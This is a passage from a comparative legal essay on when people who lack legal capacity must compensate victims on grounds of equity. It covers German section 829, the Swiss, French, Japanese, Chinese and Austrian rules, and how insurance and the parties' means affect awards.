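An incapable injurer can object that the victim should claim from a careless supervisor first. Whether an incapable victim can raise the same objection under the reversed rule remains open. German courts used to refuse it, so the cyclist could have the child's claim reduced even where careless parents could have covered the difference. Oechsler thinks this is wrong, while Spickhoff, another commentator, agrees with the courts. I find Oechsler more persuasive, since the reversed rule rests entirely on treating incapable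 injurers and incapable victims alike.

### The Swiss article and the problem of contracts

Swiss law has a much shorter rule on the same question. Article 54 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, which droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911) gives in English and French, allows a court to order an incapable person to pay for all or part of the damage on grounds of equity. The French wording is "si l'équité l'exige" (if equity requires it), which is closer to the German threshold than the English translation is. The article's second paragraph makes people who temporarily lost their capacity liable unless they prove that they were not to blame for losing it.

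The article does not list the torts it covers, require a supervisor to pay first or set a protected minimum. In version A, a Swiss judge would have to treat all of these as questions of equity, with more freedom but less guidance. Scholars have supplied some of the missing conditions. Daver's *Türk Borçlar Kanunu m. 114/II Atfı Çerçevesinde Sözleşmeye Aykırılıktan Doğan Hakkaniyet Sorumluluğu* (2022) examines the equivalent article in Turkey, which took its law of obligations from Switzerland. Swiss and Turkish writers require every element of a tort except fault, and they add the test of the imagined adult as an unwritten condition. Daver argues that without this test the law would punish people for being incapable.

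Turkey nearly extended this liability beyond incapable people. Drafts of 1985 and 2008 would have let judges order any blameless injurer to pay if the two sides' economic positions made this equitable, much as the German second commission had wanted. Such a clause would have covered the property manager in version B. A parliamentary committee removed it because it would have undermined liability for fault and left people unable to predict when they would have to pay.

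Suppose that the man in version A ran the cold store himself and had promised the wholesaler to keep the goods frozen, and that he signed while he was well, since a contract made during the episode would normally be void. In German law the rule on contractual fault refers to sections 827 and 828 but not to section 829. His illness therefore excuses the breach, and the wholesaler cannot claim compensation on grounds of equity under the contract. But the man has also damaged the wholesaler's property, which is a tort. Commentators disagree about whether section 829 applies when the same conduct is both a breach of contract and a tort.

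Switzerland has a similar dispute because the official German and French versions of its Code of Obligations differ. Article 99(3) carries tort rules over to breaches of contract. The German version refers to the rules on the extent of liability, which seems to exclude Article 54, because that article decides whether an incapable person is liable at all. The French version refers to the rules on liability for unlawful acts in general, which would include Article 54. Several Swiss and Turkish writers think the narrow reading defeats the purpose of the provision. The Turkish text is closer to the French, and Daver concludes that equity liability applies to breach of contract by analogy.

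Letting a customer claim compensation on grounds of equity seems the better result where the contract says nothing about the risk. It would be odd if a stranger whose goods the man ruined could claim and a customer could not. However, the customer chose to deal with him and, unlike the stranger, could have asked for a guarantee or insisted on insurance.

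## How different legal systems divide the loss

In France, anyone who causes damage while mentally disordered is "no less obliged to make reparation", according to the English text in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 414-3 of the French Civil Code*. In version A, the man would therefore owe the wholesaler €200,000 whether he had €10 million or €20,000, and the judge would have no reason to compare their means.

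Legal systems deal with version A in roughly four ways. Some make the incapable person pay in full, as France does. Many excuse him but let a court order payment on grounds of equity, as Germany and Switzerland do. Argentina allows such awards for involuntary acts in general. Japan and a few others excuse him completely and leave the victim to seek compensation from a careless supervisor. China fits none of these groups well, because for more than thirty years its judges could divide a loss between any two people who were not at fault.

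### Full liability

The French rule comes from a statute of 3 January 1968. AP-HP's *Assurance* (1999), legal guidance from the Paris public hospitals, gives its purpose as better protection for victims. It also tells those who manage the affairs of protected adults to check that each adult has liability insurance that does not exclude mental disorder. If a poor injurer has such a policy, the wholesaler recovers everything and the injurer keeps his savings. Without one, he loses most of what he has, the wholesaler recovers at most a tenth of the loss, and a debt of at least €180,000 remains.

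The rule removes only the excuse of insanity, so the wholesaler must still show that the man's conduct would have been wrongful in a sane person. This test resembles the German comparison with an imagined adult. In 1984 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, took the same approach to small children and stopped asking whether a child could understand the consequences of its act.

Dutch law reaches a similar result for mental disorder through article 6:165 of its civil code. In outline, a court can attribute a tort to anyone aged fourteen or over despite the disorder. For younger children, the parents are liable instead.

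Common law judges also mostly hold mentally ill adults to the ordinary standard of care. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), the English Court of Appeal found a man with schizophrenia negligent for setting himself alight and badly burning his nephew. His illness had driven what he did, but the court would have excused him only if the illness had removed all responsibility for the act. The man in version A walked to the switch and threw it himself, so he would probably be liable too.

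American lawyers have defended the same rule by arguing that juries cannot easily separate illness from bad temper or poor judgment, that defendants might fake insanity, and that relatives will watch a sick person more closely if the family's money is at risk. They also argue that any wealth an ill person has should go to the innocent victim. That last argument supports liability only for people with wealth, but the rule applies to everyone. A common law judge who thinks the rule harsh on a poor defendant usually has no power to lower the award, although in practice few victims would sue someone who cannot pay.

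These systems treat a psychotic person much like a clumsy adult who does his best. They therefore don't have to justify making only rich incapable people pay, but they give up the protection for incapable people that most civil codes treat as essential.

### Awards on grounds of equity

Austria, Italy, Portugal, Poland, Greece, Turkey and Brazil all excuse the incapable person but provide for an award on grounds of equity. In most of them, as in Germany, the victim must first seek compensation from a supervisor.

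The rules differ in ways that would matter to the wholesaler. Under article 2047 of the Italian code, the judge may award a fair indemnity, which can be much less than the damage, based on the economic position of both sides. Article 428 of the Polish code makes payment depend on the "principles of social coexistence", a socialist-era phrase that now works much like a reference to fairness, and also directs the judge to compare the parties' means. Article 489 of the Portuguese code and article 928 of the Brazilian code expressly protect what the injurer and any dependants need to live on. Article 918 of the Greek code applies where the damage cannot be covered from another source, and the judge weighs the situation of both parties.

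Turkish writers used to disagree about the basis of this liability. Most thought it rested on equity, but Daver notes that others based it on danger or on a breach of a duty of care. Lawmakers ended the argument by giving article 65 of the present code the heading "equity liability".

Article 1750 of the Argentine code is broader. It makes anyone who causes damage by an involuntary act liable on grounds of equity, unless the person acted under irresistible force. The act of someone deprived of reason counts as involuntary, so the man in version A would be liable much as he would be in Germany. The wording also seems to cover a driver who has a brain haemorrhage, a case to which German judges had to extend their statute by analogy. Article 1750 does not cover a careful person who acts voluntarily and causes damage through bad luck.

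### Only the supervisor

Japanese law has no equity claim. Under articles 712 and 713 of the Civil Code, children who cannot understand their responsibility and people with a sufficiently severe mental disorder are not liable. Article 714 instead makes whoever has a legal duty to supervise them liable, unless the supervisor was careful or the damage would have happened anyway.

The outcome can then depend on who counts as a supervisor, as a Supreme Court of Japan judgment of 1 March 2016 shows. In December 2007 a 91-year-old man with dementia left his home in Aichi prefecture while his 85-year-old wife was dozing, got onto a railway line and was killed by a train. The railway company sued the family for about 7.2 million yen in disruption costs. The trial court ordered the wife and the eldest son to pay all of it, and the appeal court ordered the wife alone to pay half. The Supreme Court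 dismissed the claim against both. It held that marriage does not by itself create a duty to supervise under article 714, and that a relative is liable like a legal supervisor only if special circumstances show that the relative had actually taken on that role.

The judgment relieved many families who look after someone at home, but the railway company had to bear its own loss. A German or Italian court could then have asked whether the dead man's estate should contribute, but in Japan that question did not arise. A son who moves in and takes charge of his father is also more likely to owe compensation than one who stays away, which is a perverse incentive.

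Lacroix (2013), in *Le cas des inaptes juridiques et leur (ir)responsabilité civile*, explains that a victim in Quebec gets nothing when the harm was caused by an adult who had temporarily lost his reason from a natural cause and had no guardian. Lacroix describes both people as potential "victims" and asks whether the law should require the person who caused the harm to repair it.

The table applies these rules to version A, assuming that nobody had a duty to supervise the man and that he had no insurance.

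| Approach | Examples | Injurer with €10 million | Injurer with €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | France, Netherlands, England | Owes €200,000 | Owes €200,000 but cannot pay it; a Dutch judge may reduce the debt |
| Equity award against incapable people | Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Italy, Portugal, Poland, Greece, Turkey, Brazil | Probably owes all or much of it | Probably owes little or nothing |
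| Equity award for involuntary acts | Argentina | Probably owes all or much of it | Probably owes little or nothing |
| Supervisor only | Japan | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

### China's general clause

In 1986 China enacted the kind of rule that German lawmakers had abandoned in the 1890s. Article 132 of its General Principles of the Civil Law allowed people to share liability according to the actual circumstances if none of them was at fault. Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Tort Law of the People's Republic of China* (2009) kept the idea but referred slightly more narrowly to the victim and "the actor". Neither article requires the person who caused the harm to lack legal capacity.

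Liu (2018), in *Socialized Liability in Chinese Tort Law*, reports that Chinese scholars trace the clause partly to the rejected German draft and partly to the Soviet civil code of 1922. Under article 406 of that code, a court could order someone to pay even if they were not liable, in view of the two sides' wealth. Soviet judges rarely did so, and the rule disappeared in 1964. Yugoslav law was another model.

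One of Liu's cases is close to version B. In July 2011 a hydropower company on a river in Chongqing released water for routine maintenance. It warned the maritime authority beforehand, let the water out gradually and sounded horns. The rising water damaged Ou Zuming's cargo boat two kilometres away. The court found that the company had followed the regulations and was not negligent. It also rejected strict liability, because releasing water was not on the statutory list of dangerous activities. It still upheld an order under article 24 that the company pay 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. The company belonged to a group with a registered capital of nearly 300 million yuan.

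The judges in that case applied the clause as its text permits. A commentary by a research institute of the Supreme People's Court, which Liu quotes, would have had them consider only wealth. Under its approach, a victim who is richer than the defendant should bear the whole loss, while a well-off defendant should bear all of it if the accident has left the victim in serious difficulty. The commentary was not binding, and an appeal court in Beijing later listed five factors, including the defendant's conduct and whether the defendant had benefited from the victim.

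How often judges used the clause is hard to establish. Liu searched the Supreme People's Court's database in July 2017 and found two cases citing article 24 from 2011 and more than 700 from 2016. Part of that growth must come from wider publication of decisions, because the public database only opened in July 2013. In *Liability Beyond Law*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2023) found 9,485 published decisions that cited either the 1986 clause or article 24. According to *Tort Law Heterodoxy in China* (2025), a later account of the same research, these came from a collection of about 25 million civil decisions, so roughly one in 2,700 cited the clause. Citations were rare, but many judges appealed to fairness or "actual circumstances" without citing anything.

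The problem was more with the courts' reasoning than with the numbers. Courts were supposed to use article 24 only when the defendant had contributed to the harm, but many ignored this. In September 2016, a married couple in a group of retirees died of wasp stings on a hike in Henan. The court found no negligence and thought that nobody could have foreseen the accident. The defendants, who had been on the same trip, had not contributed to the deaths, but the court still ordered each of them to pay 10,000 yuan because they had shared the trip's costs and formed a "temporary mutual self-assistance group".

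A case about smoking, described by Shi and Xie (2019), brought the problem to national attention. A man named Yang asked another man, Duan, to stop smoking in the lift of a Zhengzhou residential complex. They argued for less than five minutes and never touched each other. Duan became increasingly agitated and soon died of a heart attack in the property manager's office. The trial court found no necessary causal link between the request and the death, yet applied article 24 and made Yang share the loss. Duan's widow appealed for more compensation. On 23 January 2018 the intermediate court held that the article requires a legal causal link and so could not apply to Yang.

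Judges also used the clause when somebody was at fault. *Tort Law Heterodoxy in China* cites a Chinese study of 100 judgments, nearly half of which included a finding of fault, although the clause applies only when there is none. A judge who cannot decide how careless the defendant was may find it easier to split the loss, but this treats careful and careless people alike.

The study also covered 250 cases of child drowning and 250 cases of death after heavy drinking. Claimants received something in 75 per cent of the drowning cases and 85 per cent of the drinking cases. In the drowning cases where the court mentioned fairness or equity, claimants won 124 out of 126. Where it did not, they won 44 out of 99. Mentioning fairness may not have caused the awards, since a judge who has already decided to award something has more reason to mention it. But the difference does suggest that courts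 used fairness almost entirely in favour of claimants, and they seem seldom to have asked whether it might favour leaving the loss with the claimant.

The comparison of the parties' means, which limits liability in Germany and Italy, seems to have had little effect in these cases. The researchers saw few signs that the defendants were better off than the claimants, and most parties seemed to come from similar backgrounds. Companions and classmates' parents paid because they had some connection with the victim, while businesses, schools and hospitals paid because the victim had been on their premises. Only the awards against this second group regularly moved money from richer to poorer parties.

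Scholars disagree about why judges use the clause. Liu thinks they use it mainly to prevent protest, which he considers the overriding concern of the Chinese state. Stern and colleagues reply that the judgments rarely contain any sign that a claimant might gather even a few people to protest. They think courts want to acknowledge a family's grief, keep communities together and make up for weak social insurance. Both explanations rely heavily on written judgments, which record only the reasons judges chose to publish.

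### What the Civil Code changed

By 2018, China's lawmakers had concluded that judges were applying article 24 too broadly. Article 1186 of the Civil Code replaced it on 1 January 2021. China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020) translates the new article as a rule that the blameless parties share losses "in accordance with the provisions of law". Judges, who used to look at the actual circumstances, now have to find some other provision that orders sharing.

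Scholars have had to work out which provisions qualify. Zheng, in *Equitable Liability, Loss Sharing and Science of Civil Code*, argues that only specific loss-sharing rules do, because including the general principle of fairness would give judges back the discretion that lawmakers meant to take away. Li, Guo and Cheng (2024), in *Realistic Dilemma and Rule Reconstruction of Judicial Application of Fair Liability*, list the main ones, which concern emergencies, people hurt while helping others, sudden loss of consciousness, work done for private individuals, and objects falling from buildings.

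The last of these also shows that loss-sharing can change behaviour. In May 2000 an ashtray fell from a residential building and fractured Hao's skull. He could not find out who had thrown it, so he sued the twenty-two families who lived there. Two of them proved that they had been out, and the court made the other twenty pay equal shares. Lawmakers later put this solution into the tort statute, and Liu reports that some building managers have since installed cameras. Neighbours can watch each other, so loss-sharing is more likely to change their behaviour than that of hikers, who can do little about wasps.

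In version A, article 1188 of the Civil Code applies if the man lacks legal capacity and therefore has a guardian. He pays out of his own assets first, and the guardian makes up the rest, though a court may reduce the guardian's share if the guardian did everything required. This reverses the German order. The article sets no protected minimum, so the poor injurer could lose his €20,000 before the guardian pays anything. Article 1190 applies if the man normally has full capacity and only temporarily lost control of himself. He then owes "appropriate compensation" according to his financial situation, unless he was at fault for losing control or had been drinking. The wholesaler's means are not part of that rule.

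In practice the reform changed less than its wording suggests. *Tort Law Heterodoxy in China* also covers cases that arose after the code took effect. Claimants won 64 of 85 drowning cases (75 per cent, the same rate as before). In 59 of these the court found negligence, often on weak grounds. One court, for example, decided that a farmer should have fenced a rice paddy. Claimants won 91 of 116 drinking cases (78 per cent). In 15 of those, the judges found that the defendants had not been negligent but made them pay anyway.

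Some courts did become stricter. An appeal court overturned an award against a drinking companion because judges may not rely on fairness without a specific provision. But another court awarded 40,000 yuan after a child drowned when a power plant released water upstream, as it did every day. The court found no negligence and based the award on the plant's profits and the parties' ability to pay. The case is almost the same as Ou Zuming's ten years earlier, except that article 24 no longer applied.

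The Chinese record is the closest thing to a trial of the rule that the second German commission wanted. It supports the old objection that careful people would no longer be safe from claims, because the hikers and the power company had not been careless. It is weaker evidence that the clause itself caused the awards, because awards in the drowning cases did not become less frequent once the clause was gone. Judges who are determined to compensate can apparently do so by finding negligence. A similar clause might therefore have a smaller effect in a country whose judges usually leave losses where they fall, but its wording would not restrain judges who do not.

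The reform makes a difference to version B, at least in theory. Under article 24, the wholesaler could have asked a Chinese court to make the careful property manager share the loss, and Ou Zuming's case would have been a good precedent. Under article 1186, the wholesaler needs a specific provision, and none of the listed provisions fits.

### Two European models

European scholars have written two sets of non-binding model tort rules, partly to show what a common European law might look like. One of them, the Draft Common Frame of Reference, published in full in 2009, includes equity liability. Article VI.-5:301 makes a mentally incompetent person liable only if that is equitable in view of his means and all the other circumstances, and limits what he owes to reasonable recompense. A rich man in version A would therefore pay, but perhaps not the full €200,000.

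The draft has a separate rule for children, VI.-3:103. Children under seven are not liable for intentional or negligent harm, and older children need only be as careful as others their age. A child protected by these rules can still be liable if the victim cannot obtain reparation from somebody else and liability would be equitable, given the parties' means. German judges had reached the same result for careful older children by analogy in 1963.

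The Principles of European Tort Law, which another group of scholars published in 2005, contain no such claim. A judge may lower the standard of care for someone who cannot meet it because of age or mental disability. If the judge does so in version A, the man is not at fault and the wholesaler gets nothing from him. If the judge keeps the ordinary standard, the man is liable for the full loss, but article 10:401 allows the judge to reduce the damages in exceptional cases, where full compensation would be an oppressive burden on him in light of both sides' finances.

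### Equity that reduces a debt

Under the Principles, equity can only lower what a liable person owes, whereas section 829 creates the debt. Like the Principles, Article 6:109 of the Dutch code lets a judge reduce an award if paying in full would have clearly unacceptable consequences, considering the kind of liability, the relationship between the parties and the means of both. The Rotterdam district court (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2023) applied this test to a man with diminished responsibility who had been convicted of deliberate arson, and held that the conviction did not rule out a reduction.

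The two methods can produce the same figure. A German judge might order a psychotic man to pay €100,000 of a €200,000 loss, and a Dutch judge might reduce his €200,000 debt by half. The results differ in less extreme cases, because German law starts from no liability, Dutch law starts from full liability, and each treats departures from its starting point as exceptional. Suppose again that the man has €600,000 and the wholesaler €400,000. In Germany, as before, the claim fails. In the Netherlands the man probably owes the full €200,000, because losing a third of his wealth is painful but hardly a clearly unacceptable result.

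Belgium recently changed its default rule for harm caused by mentally disordered people. Under the old code, a judge could order such a person to pay all or part of what a sane person would have owed, if equity called for it. Book 6 of the new Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2025, in outline makes them liable like anyone else and lets the judge reduce the compensation on grounds of equity. A judge could award the same sum under either rule, but it is now up to the person who caused the harm to persuade the court to reduce the compensation, rather than up to the victim to persuade it to award any.

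A judge's power to reduce damages also doesn't help a victim who has no claim. In version A, it could spare a poor man part of his debt, but in version B nobody owes the wholesaler anything.

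## How courts weigh the injurer's means against the victim's loss

Suppose the wholesaler in version A has met the other requirements of section 829 by showing that a sane adult would have been at fault, that the man's illness is the only obstacle to an ordinary claim, and that no supervisor can pay. The judge must then decide whether fairness requires the man to compensate the wholesaler, and for how much of the €200,000.

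Section 829 gives little guidance on this. The judge must consider the circumstances, especially those of the two parties, and must leave the injurer enough to live on. Courts have developed a rough procedure from this. They establish what each side has and whether the injurer is markedly better off, then consider the accident itself and how serious the harm was. If all of this together requires payment, they award all or part of the loss.

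Insurance makes the injurer's means and the victim's loss harder to compare, because a liability policy can often cover everything the injurer owes, and the victim's own policy may cover the whole loss.

### What counts as means

Fischer begins with assets, debts and income. Debts matter because a man whose house is worth €500,000 isn't rich if he owes the bank €480,000. In the cyclist's case of 1994, the appeal judges considered the driver's salary, but also that living costs were clearly lower where the cyclist lived and that she was looking for better-qualified work. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned their judgment on other grounds and did not object to this part of the comparison.

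Children usually own very little, so an adult victim is nearly always the richer party. If courts compared only the child's own means with the victim's, section 829 would seldom help people hurt by children. Courts have therefore sometimes looked at the parents' means, and Fischer cites a judgment of the Federal Court of Justice of 24 April 1979 (NJW 1979, 2096) as an example. The section's history gives this approach some support, since the lawmakers had the children of rich landowners in mind.

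The commentators Schneider and Wagner criticise the practice of ordering a child to pay because the parents are rich. It in effect makes parents who supervised the child properly liable on grounds of equity, although no statute provides for such liability. The judgment formally binds only the child, so if the parents refuse to pay, the child grows up with a debt that the court calculated from the parents' wealth.

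A narrower use of the parents' means, counting only the support they give the child, is easier to defend. A child whose parents pay for food, housing and school needs less of its own savings, so more can go to the victim.

### The economic gap

German courts require a considerable economic gap between injurer and victim. Neither the statute nor the case law that Fischer reviews sets a figure or a ratio. The idea is that it would be unfair to leave the victim with the loss while the injurer suffers no disadvantage.

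This makes section 829 unusual even among rules that refer to fairness. Under section 253 of the German Civil Code, people who suffer bodily injury and some other wrongs can claim "fair compensation" for pain and suffering. In BGH (2016), the joint civil and criminal senates of the Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether judges may consider the parties' finances when they set this sum. The second criminal senate wanted to forbid it, arguing that a poor person's pain is worth as much as a rich person's and that debtors normally owe the full sum whatever they own. One of its cases concerned a man with an income of €1,200 a month who had been convicted of sexually abusing children. The trial court had ordered him to pay €12,000 to one victim and €5,000 to each of two others, apparently without considering anyone's finances.

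The joint senates refused to bar judges from considering the parties' finances, because a judge setting a fair sum may consider every circumstance. But the victim's suffering always matters most, and judges need to discuss finances only where these give a case its special character. The senates added that under section 829, whether there is any claim at all depends on the circumstances, above all the economic gap between the parties.

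The senates also said that a debtor normally owes the full financial loss, even for the slightest carelessness and however poor he is. Hardship matters only when the creditor tries to seize his property or when he goes through insolvency.

Courts can also interpret the gap between the parties quite loosely. On 19 May 1992 the Frankenthal regional court decided the case of the two children on their way home from school. According to the HVBG bulletin, they had climbed onto a garage roof, and the younger one pushed the other off. The victim fell between 2.5 and 3 metres onto concrete, fractured his skull and was left with poorer memory and concentration. The court required the injurer to be considerably better off, and found that he was because the injury meant the victim would no longer have the same chances in life and at work as the healthy boy. The bulletin does not mention a comparison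 of the families' money, or the sum awarded.

The result is understandable, since future earnings are most of a seven-year-old's wealth. But a serious injury always damages the victim's prospects. If that damage is enough to establish a gap in means, the gap follows from the harm and is no longer a separate requirement.

The wholesaler's case raises a similar question about whether the judge should count the spoiled goods among the wholesaler's assets. The wholesaler had €400,000 before the power cut and €200,000 after it, so an injurer with €600,000 had 1.5 times as much before the loss and has 3 times as much now. Comparing their means after the loss seems to fit the purpose of the rule better, because the judge has to decide whether it would be unfair to leave things as they now are. But the judge should then avoid counting the loss twice, as part of the gap in means and as a sign of how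 serious the harm was.

### Conduct and the seriousness of the harm

A gap in means between the parties is not enough to establish the claim. Fischer lists the other factors as the severity of the injury, the occasion for the act, each side's share in causing the harm, and the degree of natural fault. Judges may also respect the policy behind other rules, such as the special protection for young children in road traffic. Kötz and Wagner add that it can matter whether the activity was recognisably dangerous for the victim or the child from the start.

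In version A, these factors change little, except that spoiled stock weighs less than a bodily injury.

Two Austrian cases show how conduct can affect the amount of compensation. In OGH (2009), the Austrian Supreme Court considered the case of a boy of nearly five who was playing knights near a playground. His mother had taught him to hit trees with sticks and never other children. As he was hitting a tree, another boy of the same age came over to join in. The stick broke, and a piece flew about three metres into the other boy's eye. The injury healed, apart from a slight difference in the size of his pupils. The court put the loss at €4,576.36, including €4,000 for pain.

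The injurer had private liability insurance. The victim had accident insurance, but that insurer had refused to pay. The Supreme Court found that the injurer could bear the loss more easily because his insurer would pay. However, it awarded only half, €2,288.18, because it considered the boys' conduct equally risky, though neither was to blame. A sane adult would have been careless to hit a tree while someone was approaching, and an adult in the victim's place would have been just as careless to come so close. The court also held the injurer liable for half of any later harm, up to the sum insured.

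In OGH (1972), an eight-year-old ran out from behind his father's parked van onto a snow-covered street. A driver swerved to avoid him, skidded and hit a parked car, which cost the driver 7,475 schillings. The trial court made the boy pay three quarters. The appeal court reduced this to half, or 3,737.50 schillings, and the Supreme Court agreed. The boy had liability insurance, but the lower courts had found him slightly at fault, which is the first of the three grounds in section 1310 of the Austrian code. The Supreme Court held that this ruled out the third ground, the comparison of means, so it did not need to decide whether a judge should look at the injurer's wealth at the time of the judgment.

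German judges can award compensation for part of the loss too. Fischer compares this to reducing damages when the victim was careless, and in both cases the judge chooses a proportion.

### The protected minimum

Section 829 leaves the injurer enough for an appropriate standard of living but names no amount, because needs differ. If the injurer has a secure pension that covers his living costs, savings of €60,000 may all be available for compensation. If he is 30, cannot work and has two children, the judge would probably let him keep most of them.

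The incapable person gets stronger protection than an ordinary debtor. An ordinary debtor owes the full sum, and the law only prevents creditors from seizing some of his income and belongings, whereas the incapable person never owes the protected part.

This protection can end when the injurer dies. He then no longer needs anything for his own support, so Fischer, following Schneider, thinks a claim may arise even if it would have failed while he was alive. On this view, heirs have no protected interest in receiving the whole estate, which could be hard on a child he had been supporting. Loacker discusses two judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (BGE 74 II 202 and BGE 103 II 330) in which the liable party was an estate, so the question has also arisen under the Swiss article.

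Nobody can calculate in advance the minimum a child must be allowed to keep, because he may go on to earn nothing or a great deal. The Frankenthal court therefore wrote the limit into its finding of liability, so that the boy must pay, but never out of what he needs to support himself and his dependants.

### Does the injurer's liability insurance count?

Kötz and Wagner explain that cases like that of the rich landowner's child no longer come to court, even though inequality persists, because health insurance now protects almost everyone who suffers a bodily injury. Many children are also covered by a family liability policy that their parents bought voluntarily. Disputes about section 829 are therefore now mainly about insurance.

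Critics say it is circular to count a liability insurance policy as part of the policyholder's means. The insurer has to pay only what the policyholder owes to others, so a court must establish that debt first. If the policyholder owes money because the insurer will pay, each duty depends on the other. German lawyers call the rule that liability must be decided separately from insurance cover the separation principle.

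For decades the Reichsgericht accepted this argument in cases about pain and suffering. It changed its position in a judgment published as *Berücksichtigung einer Haftpflichtversicherung bei § 847 BGB* (1944). On a dark evening in November 1939, a farmer in Nuremberg turned his badly lit horse-drawn cart into the path of a small motorcycle and seriously injured the rider. The judges thought 8,000 Reichsmarks appropriate for the rider's pain and suffering. The farmer's modest means would normally have reduced the sum, but he had liability insurance. The court reasoned that this put him in a better economic position than someone without insurance, so paying would not burden him.

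The farmer had been careless and clearly owed something, so his insurance affected only the amount. Under section 829, counting insurance could make someone liable who would otherwise owe nothing.

The Federal Court of Justice considered how liability insurance affects a claim under section 829 on 18 December 1979 (BGHZ 76, 279). Some academics had argued that such insurance now mainly protects the victim, not the policyholder. The judges were not convinced that this was true of voluntary policies, so a voluntary policy cannot help to establish a claim. If there is a claim without it, the judge may consider the policy when setting the amount, because the insurer's payment does not reduce the protected minimum that the injurer needs to live on.

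In the cyclist's case, the same court let compulsory insurance count towards whether there is a claim, because this insurance exists for victims. Germany made car insurance compulsory in 1939 to protect people hurt in traffic. The insurer must pay the victim even if it no longer owes the policyholder anything, for example because the premium is unpaid. A 1965 statute also allowed victims to claim directly from the insurer. The court openly accepted that counting this insurance breaks the separation principle. It added that compulsory cover is not enough by itself to create a claim, because liability without fault has to remain an exception.

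The charge of circularity is weaker than it sounds. Before deciding whether the man must pay, the judge can ask who would bear the cost if he had to. The court can answer that from the terms of the policy, even if the man does not yet owe anything. A related but stronger objection is that an insurer that had nothing to do with the accident has to pay a debt that would not exist without the policy. Kötz and Wagner reply that insurers can include this cost in their premiums. That is probably true, but it means that policyholders pay a little more so that strangers can claim from them.

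Kötz and Wagner also reject the distinction between voluntary and compulsory liability insurance. They argue that section 829 requires judges to look at the parties' economic position, and that a policy improves that position whether or not the law required it. A man who had saved enough to cover his future liabilities would clearly count as wealthy, and people who pool such savings through an insurer have achieved the same thing together. On this argument, it doesn't matter whether insurance now exists mainly to protect victims.

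A liability policy differs from savings because a man can spend savings on a holiday but can use the policy only to meet liabilities. This difference supports Wagner, since giving up savings would hurt the man, while a claim on his policy costs him little or nothing.

Fischer finds Wagner's approach clearer than the court's. Oechsler would disregard liability insurance both in deciding whether a claim exists and in setting the amount. Wagner's and Oechsler's positions are both more consistent than the court's, but Wagner's fits the statute better. It would be strange to compare the parties' economic positions and leave out the one asset bought to cover liability.

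Most German commentators agree that judges should not hold an injurer's failure to buy cheap insurance against him. If he has insurance but it does not cover the damage because he caused it deliberately, the policy no longer counts as part of his means, but his intention can still count against him as natural fault.

### How Austrian courts count insurance

Austrian judges have gone much further, but gradually. The 1972 judgment about the snow-covered street treated a voluntary policy as part of the injurer's wealth under section 1310, but said that insurance alone could not justify an award. The headnote OGH (1972) records later judgments on the point, including one from April 1974 in which the Supreme Court rejected the view that a voluntary policy is not enough.

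That case was about two children who had played with matches. According to JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, the claimant wanted 97,135 schillings from them and relied partly on the liability insurance their parents had taken out for them. The trial court ordered each child to pay 45,277.50 schillings, together about 93 per cent of the claim.

The headnote OGH (1979) states most clearly that insurance alone can justify holding a child liable who owns nothing else. The statute does not limit awards to cases where the injurer is rich and the victim is poor. The test is who can bear the loss more easily, and an insured person can bear it very easily.

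In 1999 the court added that the judge should start from full compensation and should not weigh fairness as far as insurance covers the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 decision, in which the boy who was playing knights had to pay only half although his insurance would have covered everything. The two decisions fit together if the 1999 statement concerns only the injurer's ability to pay, so that the conduct of both sides can still reduce the award.

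Swiss scholars have discussed the same problem under Article 54 of the Code of Obligations. Loacker would give insurance priority over income and other assets when a judge decides who can bear the loss.

### When the victim is insured

In Germany, a victim has no claim under section 829 for any loss that an insurer has covered, or for wages that an employer keeps paying while the victim is injured. Fischer concedes that the injurer may seem to escape liability by chance, but he points out that the section is meant to spare victims an unfair hardship, which this victim no longer faces.

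An insurer that has paid a victim can ordinarily take over the victim's claim and recover the money from the person responsible. Kötz and Wagner would not allow this against an uninsured child who is liable only on grounds of equity. Recovery would shift a cost that many policyholders have shared through their premiums onto one person who was not to blame and is poorly able to pay it.

This argument is weaker if the injurer is insured too, because then the money would only move from one group of policyholders to another. In German cases about children hit by cars, where the child's health insurer claimed from the driver's insurer, the Federal Court of Justice refused to use the reversed form of section 829 to reduce the claim. Kötz and Wagner approve, because they think motorists should pay for road accidents through their own insurance. They would apply the same rule if the injurer's policy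 was voluntary.

The Austrian Supreme Court has a formula for cases under section 1310 in which both sides have cover. It first used this approach in a judgment of 1 July 1981 and stated it more clearly on 30 March 1999. In the 1999 case, the victim's fire insurance and the injurer's liability insurance were each large enough to cover the damage. The court added the two maximum sums together and divided the loss in proportion to them:

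Share of the liability insurer = loss × liability maximum ÷ (liability maximum + fire insurance maximum)

Suppose the man in version A has liability cover of €1 million, the wholesaler's stock is insured for up to €500,000, and a court treats the stock policy like fire insurance. The combined maximum is €1.5 million, so the man's insurer pays 200,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,500,000, or €133,333, and the wholesaler's insurer bears the remaining €66,667.

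This method is easy to apply, because the judge needs only the two policies and the amount of the loss. But the maximum sums are a poor guide to who should pay. If the man had a policy for €10 million, his insurer would pay €190,476 for the same accident. Policies with high limits often cost only slightly more than policies with low ones, so the formula may make an insurer bear much of the loss in return for very little extra premium.

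### Five injurers and one loss

The table below applies these rules to version A. As before, the wholesaler had €400,000, including the goods, and now has €200,000. The policies cover what the man did. Insurers normally exclude deliberate damage, but someone who was out of his mind has usually not acted deliberately in this sense.

| The man's position | German courts | Austrian courts |
|---|---|---|
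| €5 million, no insurance | Probably much or all of the €200,000 | Probably much or all of the €200,000 |
| €60,000, no insurance | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| €60,000 and voluntary cover of €1 million | Nothing | Probably €200,000 |
| €60,000 and compulsory cover of €1 million | Between nothing and €200,000 | Probably €200,000 |
| €5 million, but the wholesaler's insurer has paid in full | Nothing | €133,333 from the man's insurer if he has liability cover as in the example above |

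The man with €5 million would lose 4 per cent of his wealth by paying in full, while the wholesaler has lost half. The gap is beyond dispute, and full payment would leave the man far above the protected minimum. A German judge could hardly award nothing, but has discretion over the amount. Some judges might award less than the full loss because only goods were damaged and the man understood nothing of what he was doing.

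The man has €60,000, which makes him poorer than the wholesaler even after its loss. A German court therefore cannot order him to pay compensation on grounds of equity, because the injurer must be better off than the victim.

If the wholesaler had bought the goods on credit and had nothing left, the man would be €60,000 better off, and some judges might find that sufficient. If he needed €45,000 of it for his own support, the award could be at most €15,000.

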